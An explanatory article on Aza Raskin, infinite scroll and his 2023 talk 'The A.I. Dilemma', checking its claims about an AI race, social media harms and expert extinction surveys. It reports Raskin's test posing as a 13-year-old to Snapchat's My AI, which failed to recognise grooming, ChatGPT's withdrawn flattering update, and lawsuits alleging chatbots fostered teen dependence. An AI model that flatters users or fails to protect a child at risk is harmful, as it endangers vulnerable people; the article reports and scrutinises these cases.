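# Aza Raskin and "The A.I. Dilemma": his warnings about an AI race and his case for humane technology

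## Who Aza Raskin is and how the talk came about

Aza Raskin (born 1984) is an American interface designer who co-founded two non-profits: the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful design in consumer technology, and the Earth Species Project, which uses AI to study how animals communicate. He is best known for infinite scroll, the feature that makes social media feeds endless, and for "The A.I. Dilemma", a talk he gave with Tristan Harris in March 2023. They argued that companies racing to release AI would repeat the harms of social media on a larger scale.

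Aza Raskin's father, Jef Raskin, started the Macintosh project at Apple, and the two gave a talk on user interfaces together when Aza was ten. Aza later studied mathematics and physics at the University of Chicago, worked with his father at the Raskin Center for Humane Interfaces, and founded a software company, Humanized, after his father's death in 2005. In 2008 he and some of his staff moved to Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. He ran user experience at Mozilla Labs, became creative lead for Firefox, and left at the end of 2010 to help start a health company.

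### Infinite scroll

Infinite scroll dates from 2006. Websites then split long lists into pages, and a reader who reached the bottom had to click "next" and wait for a new page to load. A new technique, Ajax, let a page fetch more material without reloading. Raskin explained how he used it in Masters of Scale's *Designing AI for people and the planet*, an interview with the computer scientist Rana el Kaliouby. He reasoned that a designer who asks users to make a choice they don't care about has failed, and that someone still scrolling through search results hasn't found what they want, so the page should show more. He took the idea to Twitter and Google as a more efficient interface. It also fitted the design thinking of the day. Morris (2026), in *Newsletter*, points to Steve Krug's influential handbook for web designers, *Don't Make Me Think*.

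But the "next" button had also served as a stopping cue, a signal that prompts a person to decide whether to carry on. Raskin's example is a glass of wine. A drinker who finishes it decides whether to have another, and would drink a lot more if the glass refilled itself. Losing the cue hardly matters on a page of search results, because users stop when they find the right link, but a social media feed has no right link to find. The companies that run these feeds also earn more from greater engagement, meaning the time and reactions a product gets from its users, so they had a strong incentive to adopt a design that removed the cue.

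Raskin says he was blind to this. He had been thinking about friction for one user at a time, and his good intentions did not matter once companies with an incentive to capture attention adopted the feature. In a June 2019 tweet, which the forum post *Infinite scroll is a lot more than just a simple UX design* reproduces, he wrote that making something easy to use "does not mean best for the user or humanity". In later interviews he distinguishes the possible, the best use a technology allows, from the probable, the use that market incentives will favour. He thinks technologists habitually confuse the two.

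He told the story again in February 2026 as a witness in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Swift (2026), in *'Infinite scroll' inventor tells N.M. Meta jury he fell prey*, reported that Raskin told the Santa Fe jury he could not stop using his own invention even though he understood the psychology behind it. Raskin generally avoided the word "addiction". Salvatore (2026), in *'Lifetimes Wasted' From Scrolling Tech, Meta's NM Jury Hears*, reported that he described himself as an inventor of infinite scroll, which leaves room for others to have had the same idea.

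The jury found against Meta in March (Lee, 2026, *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*), and the judge ruled on remedies in August. His ruling, the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), does not name Raskin but comes close to his account. The judge found that autoplay, infinite scroll, "like counts" and push notifications make a product that many users, especially adolescents, find "very difficult to stop". That finding covers all four features together, so it does not show how much infinite scroll does alone. The judge left infinite scroll in place, partly because Meta's competitors also use it and he thought an order against one company could damage it unreasonably. He also saw a risk of conflict with the First Amendment and with Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what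 their users post. He wrote that any change would have to come from the legislative or executive branch.

Raskin's best-known number is much less well supported. He told el Kaliouby that scrolling wastes "something like half a million human lifetimes" every month, but added that he did not remember the exact figure. Masters of Scale's *I regret it*, a short clip from the interview, labels it "his estimate". Morris attributes to him a figure of 200,000 lifetimes a day, about twelve times that rate. No published calculation for either figure has come to light.

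As a rough check, if a lifetime is 75 years, half a million lifetimes a month is a little over two hours a day for each of five billion people. That is plausible as the total time people spend on social media, but hard to believe as the extra time caused by one design feature, and it counts every minute as wasted. The larger figure cannot be right, because it would require about sixteen hours a day from every person on Earth, including infants.

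### What Raskin means by "humane"

The word "humane" in the Center's name comes from Jef Raskin, who wanted computers to respond to human needs and be considerate of human frailties. His son Aza explains the idea through ergonomics, the study of how to fit objects to the people who use them. A chair-maker who ignores how the body bends will make chairs that hurt. Aza Raskin argues that designers who don't understand attention or habit will likewise build software that hurts people psychologically, and that the same kind of ignorance about communities damages society's ability to hold together. The harm grows as technology becomes more powerful. Humane technology is designed around human weaknesses so that it protects people from exploitation.

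Raskin dislikes the phrase "unintended consequences" and prefers "unconsidered", because he thinks anyone who looks could foresee many of them. He asks technologists to "red-team" a product by working out how bad actors could misuse it, and to "yellow-team" it by working out what ordinary companies under bad incentives will do with it. He points out that civil engineers sit exams and doctors swear an oath, while programmers, who he thinks have more power, do neither.

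Raskin grants that some effects are hard to predict, and claims only that designers could foresee far more than they try to. His own invention, infinite scroll, is an awkward test of that claim. He designed it for blog posts and search results, before social media companies had taken it up, and it is unclear how much of what followed even a careful attempt to predict its effects in 2006 would have caught.

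### The Center, the film and the animals

Raskin, Harris and Randima Fernando founded the Center for Humane Technology in 2018. Harris had been a design ethicist at Google and had left to campaign against the industry's competition for attention. The Center advises legislators and trains technologists, but it reached most people through *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary about what social media's business model does to its users, in which all three founders appear. Harris and Raskin also host the podcast *Your Undivided Attention*, which the Center describes as an exploration of emerging technologies and how they fit into "a humane future". The September 2026 notes to *Can We Still Make Humane Technology?*, from Utopias with Dr. Ramesh Srinivasan, list Raskin as a featured expert in a newer Netflix documentary, *The AI Doc*.

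Raskin also builds AI himself at the Earth Species Project, which he co-founded in 2017. He traces the idea for the project to a radio report about researchers in Ethiopia who were transcribing the calls of gelada monkeys by hand. Around 2013, the idea became more technically feasible with embeddings, which represent words as points in space so that words with related meanings lie near one another. The points for English form a shape that roughly matches the shapes for German, Japanese or Urdu, so a computer can translate between these languages by lining up their shapes. Raskin originally hypothesized that the communication of whales or dolphins might have a shape as well.

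Translation of that kind remains a hope, and the results he has reported so far are more modest. The project's model, NatureLM, does better on animal sounds if it is first trained on human speech and music, which suggests that animal and human sounds share some structure. He also told el Kaliouby about work with university biologists on a group of crows that raise their chicks communally. The crows wear small recording backpacks, and the project's models picked out a call that a bird makes after landing in the nest, which gets the chicks ready to eat. About 70 per cent of the crows' calls appear to be quiet, close-range ones that a researcher listening from a distance would miss. This is Raskin's own spoken account, and he gave no error rates or sample sizes. But his work on the project makes it hard to cast him as an opponent of AI, and he raised it himself at the start of the 2023 talk.

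### From private briefings to a public video

The talk began with people inside the AI industry, according to the Center for Humane Technology. On its page *The AI Dilemma*, written later, the Center says that insiders approached it with concerns as generative AI took off, and that it recognised patterns it knew from social media. It dates this to the spring of 2023, which must be slightly late, since the best-known version of the talk took place on 9 March. Harris said on stage that it felt like getting a call in 1944 from Robert Oppenheimer, saying that the world is about to change and the deployment is dangerous, and asking for outside help. He added that "Oppenheimer" stood for a large number of worried people. The Center names none of them, so outsiders cannot judge how senior or representative they were.

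The Center turned these concerns into slides. According to the episode notes, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), it showed them to heads of institutions and major media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco. The version that became famous was given at "a private gathering in San Francisco" for technologists and decision-makers, according to Center for Humane Technology's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak introduced the speakers.

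The talk took place on 9 March 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4 and so before that month's open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Some critics have placed the talk after the letter, understandably, since the public did not have access to it until later. The Center for Humane Technology released it as a podcast episode on 24 March, and by 31 March Boing Boing's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) was recommending it, with a warning that events had already overtaken parts of it. The video, Center for Humane Technology's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), followed on 5 April and now has 3.6 million views, according to the Center. Aspen Ideas' *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) records that Harris and Raskin also held a session under the same title at that year's Aspen festival, so a quotation from "the talk" may come from either event.

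### "You can start to treat absolutely everything as language"

Much of the talk depends on one technical idea, the large language model, which is an AI system that developers train to predict text. They hide a word in a passage or cut the passage short, and have the system predict what is missing. A program compares the prediction with the real word and slightly adjusts the system's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the right word more likely next time. Developers repeat this over a large part of the internet. The finished model writes by predicting the next word, adding it to the text, and predicting again.

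Raskin told the audience that the same trick works on almost anything. In the transcript on The Singju Post, which seems to swap the two speakers in places, he credits the change to the transformer, a design for such systems that researchers introduced in 2017. The model treats an image as a row of small patches and predicts the missing one. It can treat a recording as a string of tiny sounds, and it can handle computer code, DNA and brain scans in the same way. "Language" here means any data that can be divided into ordered pieces, some of which help to predict others, and the term does not imply that a strand of DNA has meaning as a sentence does.

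Two consequences mattered to the argument. When Raskin was a student, fields such as computer vision and speech recognition had separate textbooks and even separate buildings. Now they used the same underlying technology, so an advance in one could quickly help the rest. A model could also translate between kinds of data, such as from a written description to a picture, or from a brain scan to an image of what the person was looking at.

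Raskin was simplifying. Many image generators then worked by diffusion, in which a model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, and the Center for Humane Technology lists a diffusion study of brain scans among the talk's citations. He also exaggerated in saying that an advance in one field "immediately" became an advance in every other. His broader observation holds up better, since researchers were carrying the same designs and training methods from one field to the next.

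The speakers coined the nickname "Gollem-class AIs" for these systems, from the initials of "generative large language multimodal models". (Multimodal models handle several kinds of data.) Harris tied the name to the golem of Jewish folklore, a clay figure that gains powers its maker did not put there. He was thinking of emergent capabilities, which appear in larger models without anyone having designed or predicted them. He said he was not claiming that the systems had minds or goals of their own.

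### What the speakers said they were not arguing

Raskin began by acknowledging AI's benefits. He had recently used ChatGPT to make himself a Spanish tutor in about fifteen minutes, and he had made the presentation's opening music video with AI in under 48 hours. He said of the idea that AI brings nothing good, "That's not what we're saying." The Center for Humane Technology also acknowledges that AI may help cure cancer or address climate change, but adds that a bad enough dystopia would make such gains worthless.

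Harris wanted to slow the release of AI systems to the public, but he and Raskin did not ask anyone to stop building AI. "This is not about stopping the research," Harris said.

The third disclaimer concerned what Harris called the "AGI apocalypse". Raskin described this as an AI becoming smarter than people across the board, improving itself, and carrying out a badly chosen wish with fatal results. He called it "a significant and real concern" but said that their subject was the race between a handful of companies, which they derived from three "rules of technology". The speakers did not keep to this subject very well. Harris had opened the presentation with a survey figure about human extinction through loss of control over AI and returned to it near the end, so a listener could reasonably have concluded that extinction was their main concern.

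## The argument that an AI race will repeat the harms of social media

Raskin set out the three rules near the start of the talk and repeated them at the end. First, a new technology uncovers a new class of responsibilities. Second, if the technology confers power, it starts a race. Third, if the competitors do not coordinate, the race ends in tragedy, and no single competitor can stop it.

### Cameras and the first rule

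Raskin illustrates the first rule with the camera. In The Singju Post transcript, he says that Americans did not need a legal right to privacy until mass-produced cameras went on sale, and that Louis Brandeis then had to invent one "essentially from scratch". He later went further on Masters of Scale, saying that Brandeis ended up "adding it to the Constitution".

That is not what Brandeis did. He was a Boston lawyer in 1890, when he and Samuel Warren published *The Right to Privacy* in the Harvard Law Review, two years after Kodak's first camera went on sale. He joined the Supreme Court only in 1916, and no amendment has added a general right to privacy to the Constitution. He and Warren built on existing law, arguing that judges already protected private letters and unpublished writings and that the same principle should cover photographs and newspaper gossip.

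The real history still fits the rule quite well, because cameras had created a problem that existing law handled badly and lawmakers were slow to deal with it. In 1902 New York's highest court refused to recognise a right to privacy in Abigail Roberson's suit over flour advertisements that used her portrait without permission. The state legislature passed a privacy statute the next year, 13 years after the article.

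Raskin also says that nobody needed a "right to be forgotten" until the internet could store records of people's pasts indefinitely, and that nobody has needed a right to keep their thoughts private from a machine that reads brain scans. Such cases are easy to find in hindsight, but the rule gives no way to tell in advance what the new responsibility will be or who should bear it.

### From first contact to second contact

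The other two rules come from the speakers' account of social media. Their argument from social media to AI has four premises:

1. Social media was society's first contact with AI, and it did serious harm that nobody intended.
2. The harm came from a race for attention, which no company could leave on its own.
3. By the time people recognised the harm, social media had become too entangled with the rest of society to regulate easily.
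4. Companies that release generative AI, the second contact, face similar incentives and have a more powerful technology.

They concluded that AI companies will repeat the harm on a larger scale unless they coordinate before AI becomes entangled too.

Raskin calls the two contacts "curation AI" and "creation AI". Curation AI is the algorithm that chooses which posts a social media user sees, which companies set to maximise engagement. Creation AI refers to generative models, which produce the material themselves. In a 2026 interview, Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*, Raskin called the feed algorithm "a baby AI" because it could only rearrange what people had made.

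The second premise determines what kind of remedy could work. Raskin told the audience that tackling addiction, disinformation and mental health one at a time would be "playing whack-a-mole", because the race would keep producing new problems. He has since said that Mark Zuckerberg could have foreseen in 2012 that Facebook would have to pursue ever younger users or lose them to a competitor, and could have used his influence to get rules that bound every platform, including his own.

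Harris gave most of the examples of entanglement. He said that teenagers without a Snapchat or Instagram account are socially excluded, journalists need Twitter to promote their work, and election campaigns run through the same feeds. He also acknowledged that social media did connect friends and help small businesses find customers, as the industry had promised. Raskin's distinction between the possible and the probable is meant to explain how those benefits could be real but still a poor guide to what would happen. He puts the chance that market incentives will capture a new technology at "95% to 99%", but offers no count of technologies to support the figure.

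Raskin's later evidence weakens the third premise. He said in 2026 that a quarter of the world's population lives in countries that have banned social media for children or said they will, and that this began with Australia acting alone. If so, entanglement makes regulation slower and harder but does not rule it out. The bans are consistent with his rule about coordination, because a national law binds all the competing companies at once.

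### The race as a game

A simple game illustrates the race dynamic. Two AI companies, A and B, each choose whether to release a new system or hold it back, and each wants the highest score it can get. The scores are invented and do not come from the talk.

| Choices | Scores for A and B, no shared harm | Scores for A and B, shared harm of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A releases, B holds back | 4, 1 | 1, −2 |
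| A holds back, B releases | 1, 4 | −2, 1 |
| Both release | 2, 2 | −1, −1 |

Without a shared harm, each side does better by releasing, whatever the other does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by holding back. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by holding back. B faces the same choice, so both release and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

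The last column subtracts 3 from every outcome in which anyone releases, to represent a harm that both companies suffer. If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too, getting 3 instead of 1. But if B releases, A still does better by releasing, because the harm will happen anyway. The companies could therefore end up both holding back or both releasing, depending on what each expects the other to do.

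Company A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that company B will hold back too. In general, if the shared harm is *h*, that chance must be greater than 1/*h*, so the companies need less trust in each other when the harm is worse.

This helps to explain Raskin's remark in 2026 that the fear of everyone losing has to become greater than the fear of losing to a rival, at which point "the game theory changes". It also explains why he emphasizes common knowledge, where everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A company that privately expects a disaster will still release its AI if it thinks its rival is about to do the same.

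Raskin's model is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that about 100 million Americans watched. He says it depressed Ronald Reagan and created the conditions for the "Reykjavik accords". The 1986 Reykjavik summit ended without an agreement, though it helped prepare for a treaty the following year. It is hard to know how much the film contributed. Raskin thinks leaders lack comparable knowledge about AI. He says that when he asked a United Nations audience of 100 or 200 people whether they knew of several alarming incidents involving AI systems, two or three raised their hands.

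The game has only two players, which makes it too optimistic in at least one respect. If A has five rivals and each is independently 80 per cent likely to hold back, the chance that all five will do so is slightly less than one in three. With the same scores, A should then release.

### Is it really a race?

The researcher Katja Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that AI is not clearly an arms race, even though companies are plainly going fast. By her definition, a race is only an arms race if going fast is the best selfish strategy. She imagines chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but they have misunderstood what they stand to gain. She also imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

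The Trojan horse image implies a different game. A city that pulls in a horse full of soldiers makes its own position worse, even if its neighbours have already done the same. If a second release likewise makes each company lose more than one extra point, holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does, and there is no dilemma. Grace's point matters because people use the supposed race to justify imposing risks on others and to dismiss coordination as hopeless.

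Raskin agrees with part of this. He says that the competitors are not building "a weapon that we can control", and that talk of winning depends on the illusion that they are. But he reports that people inside the companies expect the winner to gain a lasting advantage. The first company to automate AI research could gain a runaway lead by using its AI to build better AI, which would then improve itself further.

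In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt that such a lead would last. They write mainly about the United States and China, but much of their argument applies to companies. AI has no finish line comparable to landing on the Moon. Users can switch easily between models, and a company's discoveries soon reach its competitors through published papers, departing staff and copying. When OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, it kept its methods largely secret. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later.

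In the game, a short-lived lead would reduce the 4 that a company gets for releasing alone. If that number fell below 3, a company would do best to hold back when the other did, even without a shared harm. Arbel and Tokson accept that self-improving AI could be an exception, but they expect diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity to let others catch up. This is the main disagreement between their account and the one Raskin attributes to people in the industry, and it remains unsettled.

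They also warn that talk of a race can create one, because each side sees the other's investment as a threat and responds. Raskin has a similar worry about the word "inevitable", and compares using it to casting a spell. His own talk about arms races could have the same effect, even though he wants to end them.

Companies may still respond to one another, and Raskin gives ChatGPT as an example. He says that Google held back a comparable system, and that OpenAI hurried ChatGPT's release after hearing that Anthropic might go first. His account is second-hand, but it describes the behaviour his second rule predicts. Grace, Arbel and Tokson give good reasons to think this behaviour depends on what companies believe they can win, and those beliefs may be wrong.

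### How settled are social media's harms?

Harris told the 2023 audience that social media had been enough to "break humanity". The harms he listed included addiction, shortened attention spans, polarisation and the breakdown of democracy. The evidence is much better for some of these harms than for others.

The largest experiments on politics took place around the 2020 US election. In one, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues worked with Meta to give a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, while the others kept the usual algorithm (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). Over three months, people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, which supports the claim that the algorithms increase engagement. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy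 sources, but the researchers found no significant difference in polarisation between the two groups.

That result counts somewhat against the talk's argument, but three months is short, and changing a few people's feeds cannot show what happens when a whole society uses such feeds for a decade. Bagchi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feed in the experiment may have contained less misinformation than usual.

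A later experiment did find that a feed's ranking can affect partisan hostility. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign, moving posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms up or down. Seeing fewer of these posts made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two points colder. The experiment does not show how much X's own algorithm had contributed to hostility, or whether the change lasted.

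In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) used another of the 2020 experiments to study mental health. They paid people to leave one of the platforms for six weeks before the election. Emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations among those who left Facebook and 0.04 among those who left Instagram, compared with people who left for only one week. The effects are real but small, and the participants were adults.

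The New Mexico trial, in which Raskin testified, was about children. It had two phases, which answered different questions. In the first, the jury decided whether Meta had misled young users about the risks of its platforms. It found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in all. In the second, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had helped to cause a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. He ordered it to pay another $567 million, mostly for treating young people. Meta said it would appeal, the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reported. (The state's separate case over Facebook privacy produced the $25 billion penalty that PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026)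 covered in October.)

The judge's ruling on causation goes much further than the experiments. According to the First Judicial District Court, the state's expert Zachary Ward estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. Three experts for Meta replied that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes such harm. The judge thought Meta's experts had taken too narrow a view of the evidence and found Ward's analysis reasonable.

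A court found this, so it deserves more weight than an allegation. But the law did not require Meta's platforms to be the only or even the main cause. Ward relied partly on a 2023 survey and adjusted for the other influences it recorded. This could not account for influences the survey missed, and it is hard to rule out that unhappiness leads teenagers to use social media more.

Small average effects could also hide severe harm to a minority. Lubin (2026), an expert witness for the state, makes this case in *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters*. He cites trial data showing that the most active 1 per cent of New Mexico teenagers spent more than 30 hours a week on Facebook and Instagram. An experiment that averages over typical users could easily miss harm to this group. But hours of use alone do not show how much harm the platforms did.

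The trial also bears on the claim that nobody intended the harm. The judge found that Meta knowingly designed its platforms to maximise engagement, including in ways that harmed teenagers. Witnesses described a 2018 internal report that called autoplay and endless scroll "addictive-like".

The judge's remedies partly support the third rule. He left infinite scroll in place because of concern about competitors, and PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) noted that this concern also covered algorithmic recommendations. But he imposed other limits on Meta alone. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* lists a ban on most notifications to under-18s at night and during school, and a cap of 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram. The judge evidently thought that Meta could survive some restraints its rivals didn't face.

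The talk's first premise is strongest on compulsive use and harm to some young people. The case for a "breakdown of democracy" is much weaker, and the New Mexico court did not consider it.

### The race to intimacy

Raskin's most specific prediction from the analogy was a "race to intimacy". He said that social media companies had competed for attention, and that AI companies would compete to make their chatbots the "primary intimate relationship in your life". He later explained the incentive by citing Reed Hastings of Netflix, who had said his company's chief competitor was sleep. Raskin said an AI companion's chief competitor is the user's relationships with other people.

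His evidence in 2023 was a test of My AI, a chatbot that Snapchat had placed at the top of users' lists of friends. Raskin posed as a 13-year-old who had met someone 18 years older on the app. The adult was planning a surprise trip out of state, where the child would celebrate a birthday and have sex for the first time. My AI responded enthusiastically to the trip. It mentioned safe sex and waiting until ready, but also suggested candles and music. In the exchange Raskin read out, none of its replies identified the adult's behaviour as grooming.

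One conversation can show that a chatbot's safeguards allow a very serious failure, though not how often the chatbot fails. Harris exaggerated My AI's immediate reach by mentioning Snapchat's 100 million users under 25, since Snap had released it ten days earlier and only to paying subscribers. In April 2023 Snap opened the chatbot to everyone and said it would now take a user's age into account.

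Britain's data protection regulator provisionally found in October 2023 that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks My AI posed to children. It closed the case the following year after Snap carried out a fuller assessment. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission referred a complaint about My AI's alleged harm to young users to the Justice Department. The referral meant that the agency had reason to suspect a violation but had not found that Snap broke the law.

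The most serious allegations concern suicide. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died. A federal judge allowed most of her case to proceed, and the company agreed to settle with her and several other families in January 2026. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his dependence on it and discouraged him from letting his family see that he was in danger. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says that ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to seek help.

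Raskin told el Kaliouby that the Center for Humane Technology had been an expert witness in "a couple of the lawsuits" against the two companies, so it is not a neutral observer. He called the chatbot's behaviour in the Raine case "an obvious consequence of training for engagement", but no court has found that. A settlement does not establish what caused a death, and a ruling that lets a case proceed means only that the allegations could support a claim if true.

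A milder version of his explanation has better evidence. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had given too much weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. Like time spent, ratings reward a chatbot for pleasing people in the moment, though the two measures are not the same.

Whether chatbots make people lonelier is harder to establish. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025) report a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot through text or one of two voice styles, and to have different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, depended on it more emotionally and socialised less with other people. But the trial did not randomly assign how much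 each person used the chatbot, so this result is a correlation, and lonely people may have talked to it more.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) found that only 1.9 per cent of messages from ordinary users concerned relationships or personal reflection. The business incentives also differ from those of social media, at least so far. ChatGPT has earned most of its money from subscriptions, so extra hours of conversation use computing power without directly bringing in revenue. That difference may shrink, since OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertising.

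## The talk's factual claims and predictions, checked against later evidence

Harris and Raskin supported their argument with survey figures, research results and predictions with specific dates. As of late 2026, there is enough evidence to check most of these claims, and their quality varies widely.

### The extinction survey

Harris told the audience that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance that humans will go extinct "from our inability to control AI". He asked whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10 per cent chance of going down. The comparison reached many more people two weeks later, when Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) used it to open a New York Times essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*. (Yuval Noah Harari is a historian and the author of *Sapiens*.)

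The figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The lead researcher at AI Impacts is Katja Grace, who also made the Trojan horse argument about the AI race. Her team contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. Each person saw a random selection of questions, and only 162 answered the one Harris cited. It asked how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but Harris left out the disempowerment.

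Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, fact-checked the claim in April 2023 and counted 81 people who had answered 10 per cent or more, half of the 162. In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argued that 81 people cannot represent half of a field with hundreds of thousands of members. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) objected that only 3 per cent of the experts contacted had answered the question at all.

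The small sample matters less than these critics suggest. If the 162 were a random draw from the whole group, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points. The 3 per cent figure also groups people who ignored the survey with respondents who never saw the question. Grace made this point in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025, and added that in the 2023 survey an average of 96 per cent of those who saw a question answered it.

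A bigger worry is that the 83 per cent of people contacted in 2022 who did not reply may have held different views. Grace answers that the 2023 invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median probability of extinction or disempowerment as everyone else. But that median was 5 per cent, so her comparison does not support Harris's figure of 10 per cent.

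The answers also differed with the wording of the question. In 2022 a separate group estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or disempowerment in any way, and their median was 5 per cent. Loss of control is only one of those ways, so its median should have been lower, but it was higher. AI Impacts suggests that this was due either to chance or to a familiar bias, in which people judge a specific story more likely than a general one.

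The New York Times essay described the broader question but gave the result of the narrower one. It attributed that result to "over 700" researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", although AI Impacts had chosen them for their conference papers. Raskin was more accurate on NBC where, according to the forum post *Video Link*, he said that nearly half of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". That matches a question that 559 people answered.

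Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report a larger survey from October 2023, with 2,778 respondents.

| Outcome in the question | Answers, 2022 | Gave 10% or more, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Gave 10% or more, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run result, such as extinction | 559 | 48% | 2,704 | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 149 | under half | 1,321 | 47% |
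| The same, from inability to control AI | 162 | 50% | 661 | 51% |
| The same, from AI within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 655 | 41% |

Harris's number therefore held up in a sample four times as large, but he had picked the question that produces the highest figure. Some researchers object to the survey's approach. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined to take part because many questions were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen.

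The aeroplane comparison is weaker than the survey figure. Aircraft engineers have test results and a long record of crashes to draw on, and nobody has anything similar for superhuman AI. Most survey respondents also did not want progress to slow. In 2023, 35 per cent wanted AI progress to be slower over the next five years and 39 per cent wanted it faster, though 70 per cent thought society should give safety research a higher priority.

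Some people building the most advanced systems are more worried than the typical respondent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10 per cent. Estimates like his are personal judgements, but they suggest that the concern is not just an artefact of one questionnaire.

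### Emergent abilities

Raskin said that as models grow, they repeatedly fail at arithmetic until, "at some point, boom", they can do it, and that nobody can predict when. The idea of emergent capabilities came from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022).

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sudden jumps often come from how the tests are scored. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right half the time, and its errors are independent, it will score about 3 per cent. At 80 per cent accuracy per digit it will score 33 per cent, and at 95 per cent it will score 77 per cent. The model's steady improvement therefore appears as a sudden rise in its score. In one large collection of tests, more than 92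 per cent of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gave credit for near misses.

This explains many of the jumps, but they can still be harmful, because a person who wants a correct sum or working attack code needs the complete answer. Raskin was right that developers often can't tell in advance what a larger model will be able to do. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found that performance on specific tasks followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39 per cent of the cases they examined.

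Later tests weakened his example of theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes. He said that GPT had reached the level of a seven-year-old by January 2022 and almost that of a nine-year-old by November. The psychologist Michal Kosinski had reported those results in February 2023. In a typical test, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model must predict what she thinks is inside. Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, soon showed that small changes to the tests could make the model fail. When he made the bag transparent, the model still predicted that she would believe the label.

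Kosinski then wrote harder tests, with control versions to catch lucky guesses, and published the results in 2024 as *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*. The November 2022 model, which Raskin had compared to a child of almost nine, solved 20 per cent of them. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, about as many as a six-year-old. The trend Raskin described was real, but the ages he gave were not reliable. Raskin also called the ability a "strategy level", but theory of mind tests do not measure strategy.

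Harris said that the models had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry", and that their makers had given more than 100 million people the ability to make nerve gas with supplies from Home Depot. Raskin agreed. The likely source is *Is GPT-3 all you need for low-data discovery in chemistry?*, which Jablonka, Schwaller and colleagues posted in February 2023. They trained GPT-3 further on small sets of chemical data, and it then predicted the properties of molecules and materials about as well as specialised systems. The researchers had therefore taught the model these tasks, none of which was to write a recipe for a weapon.

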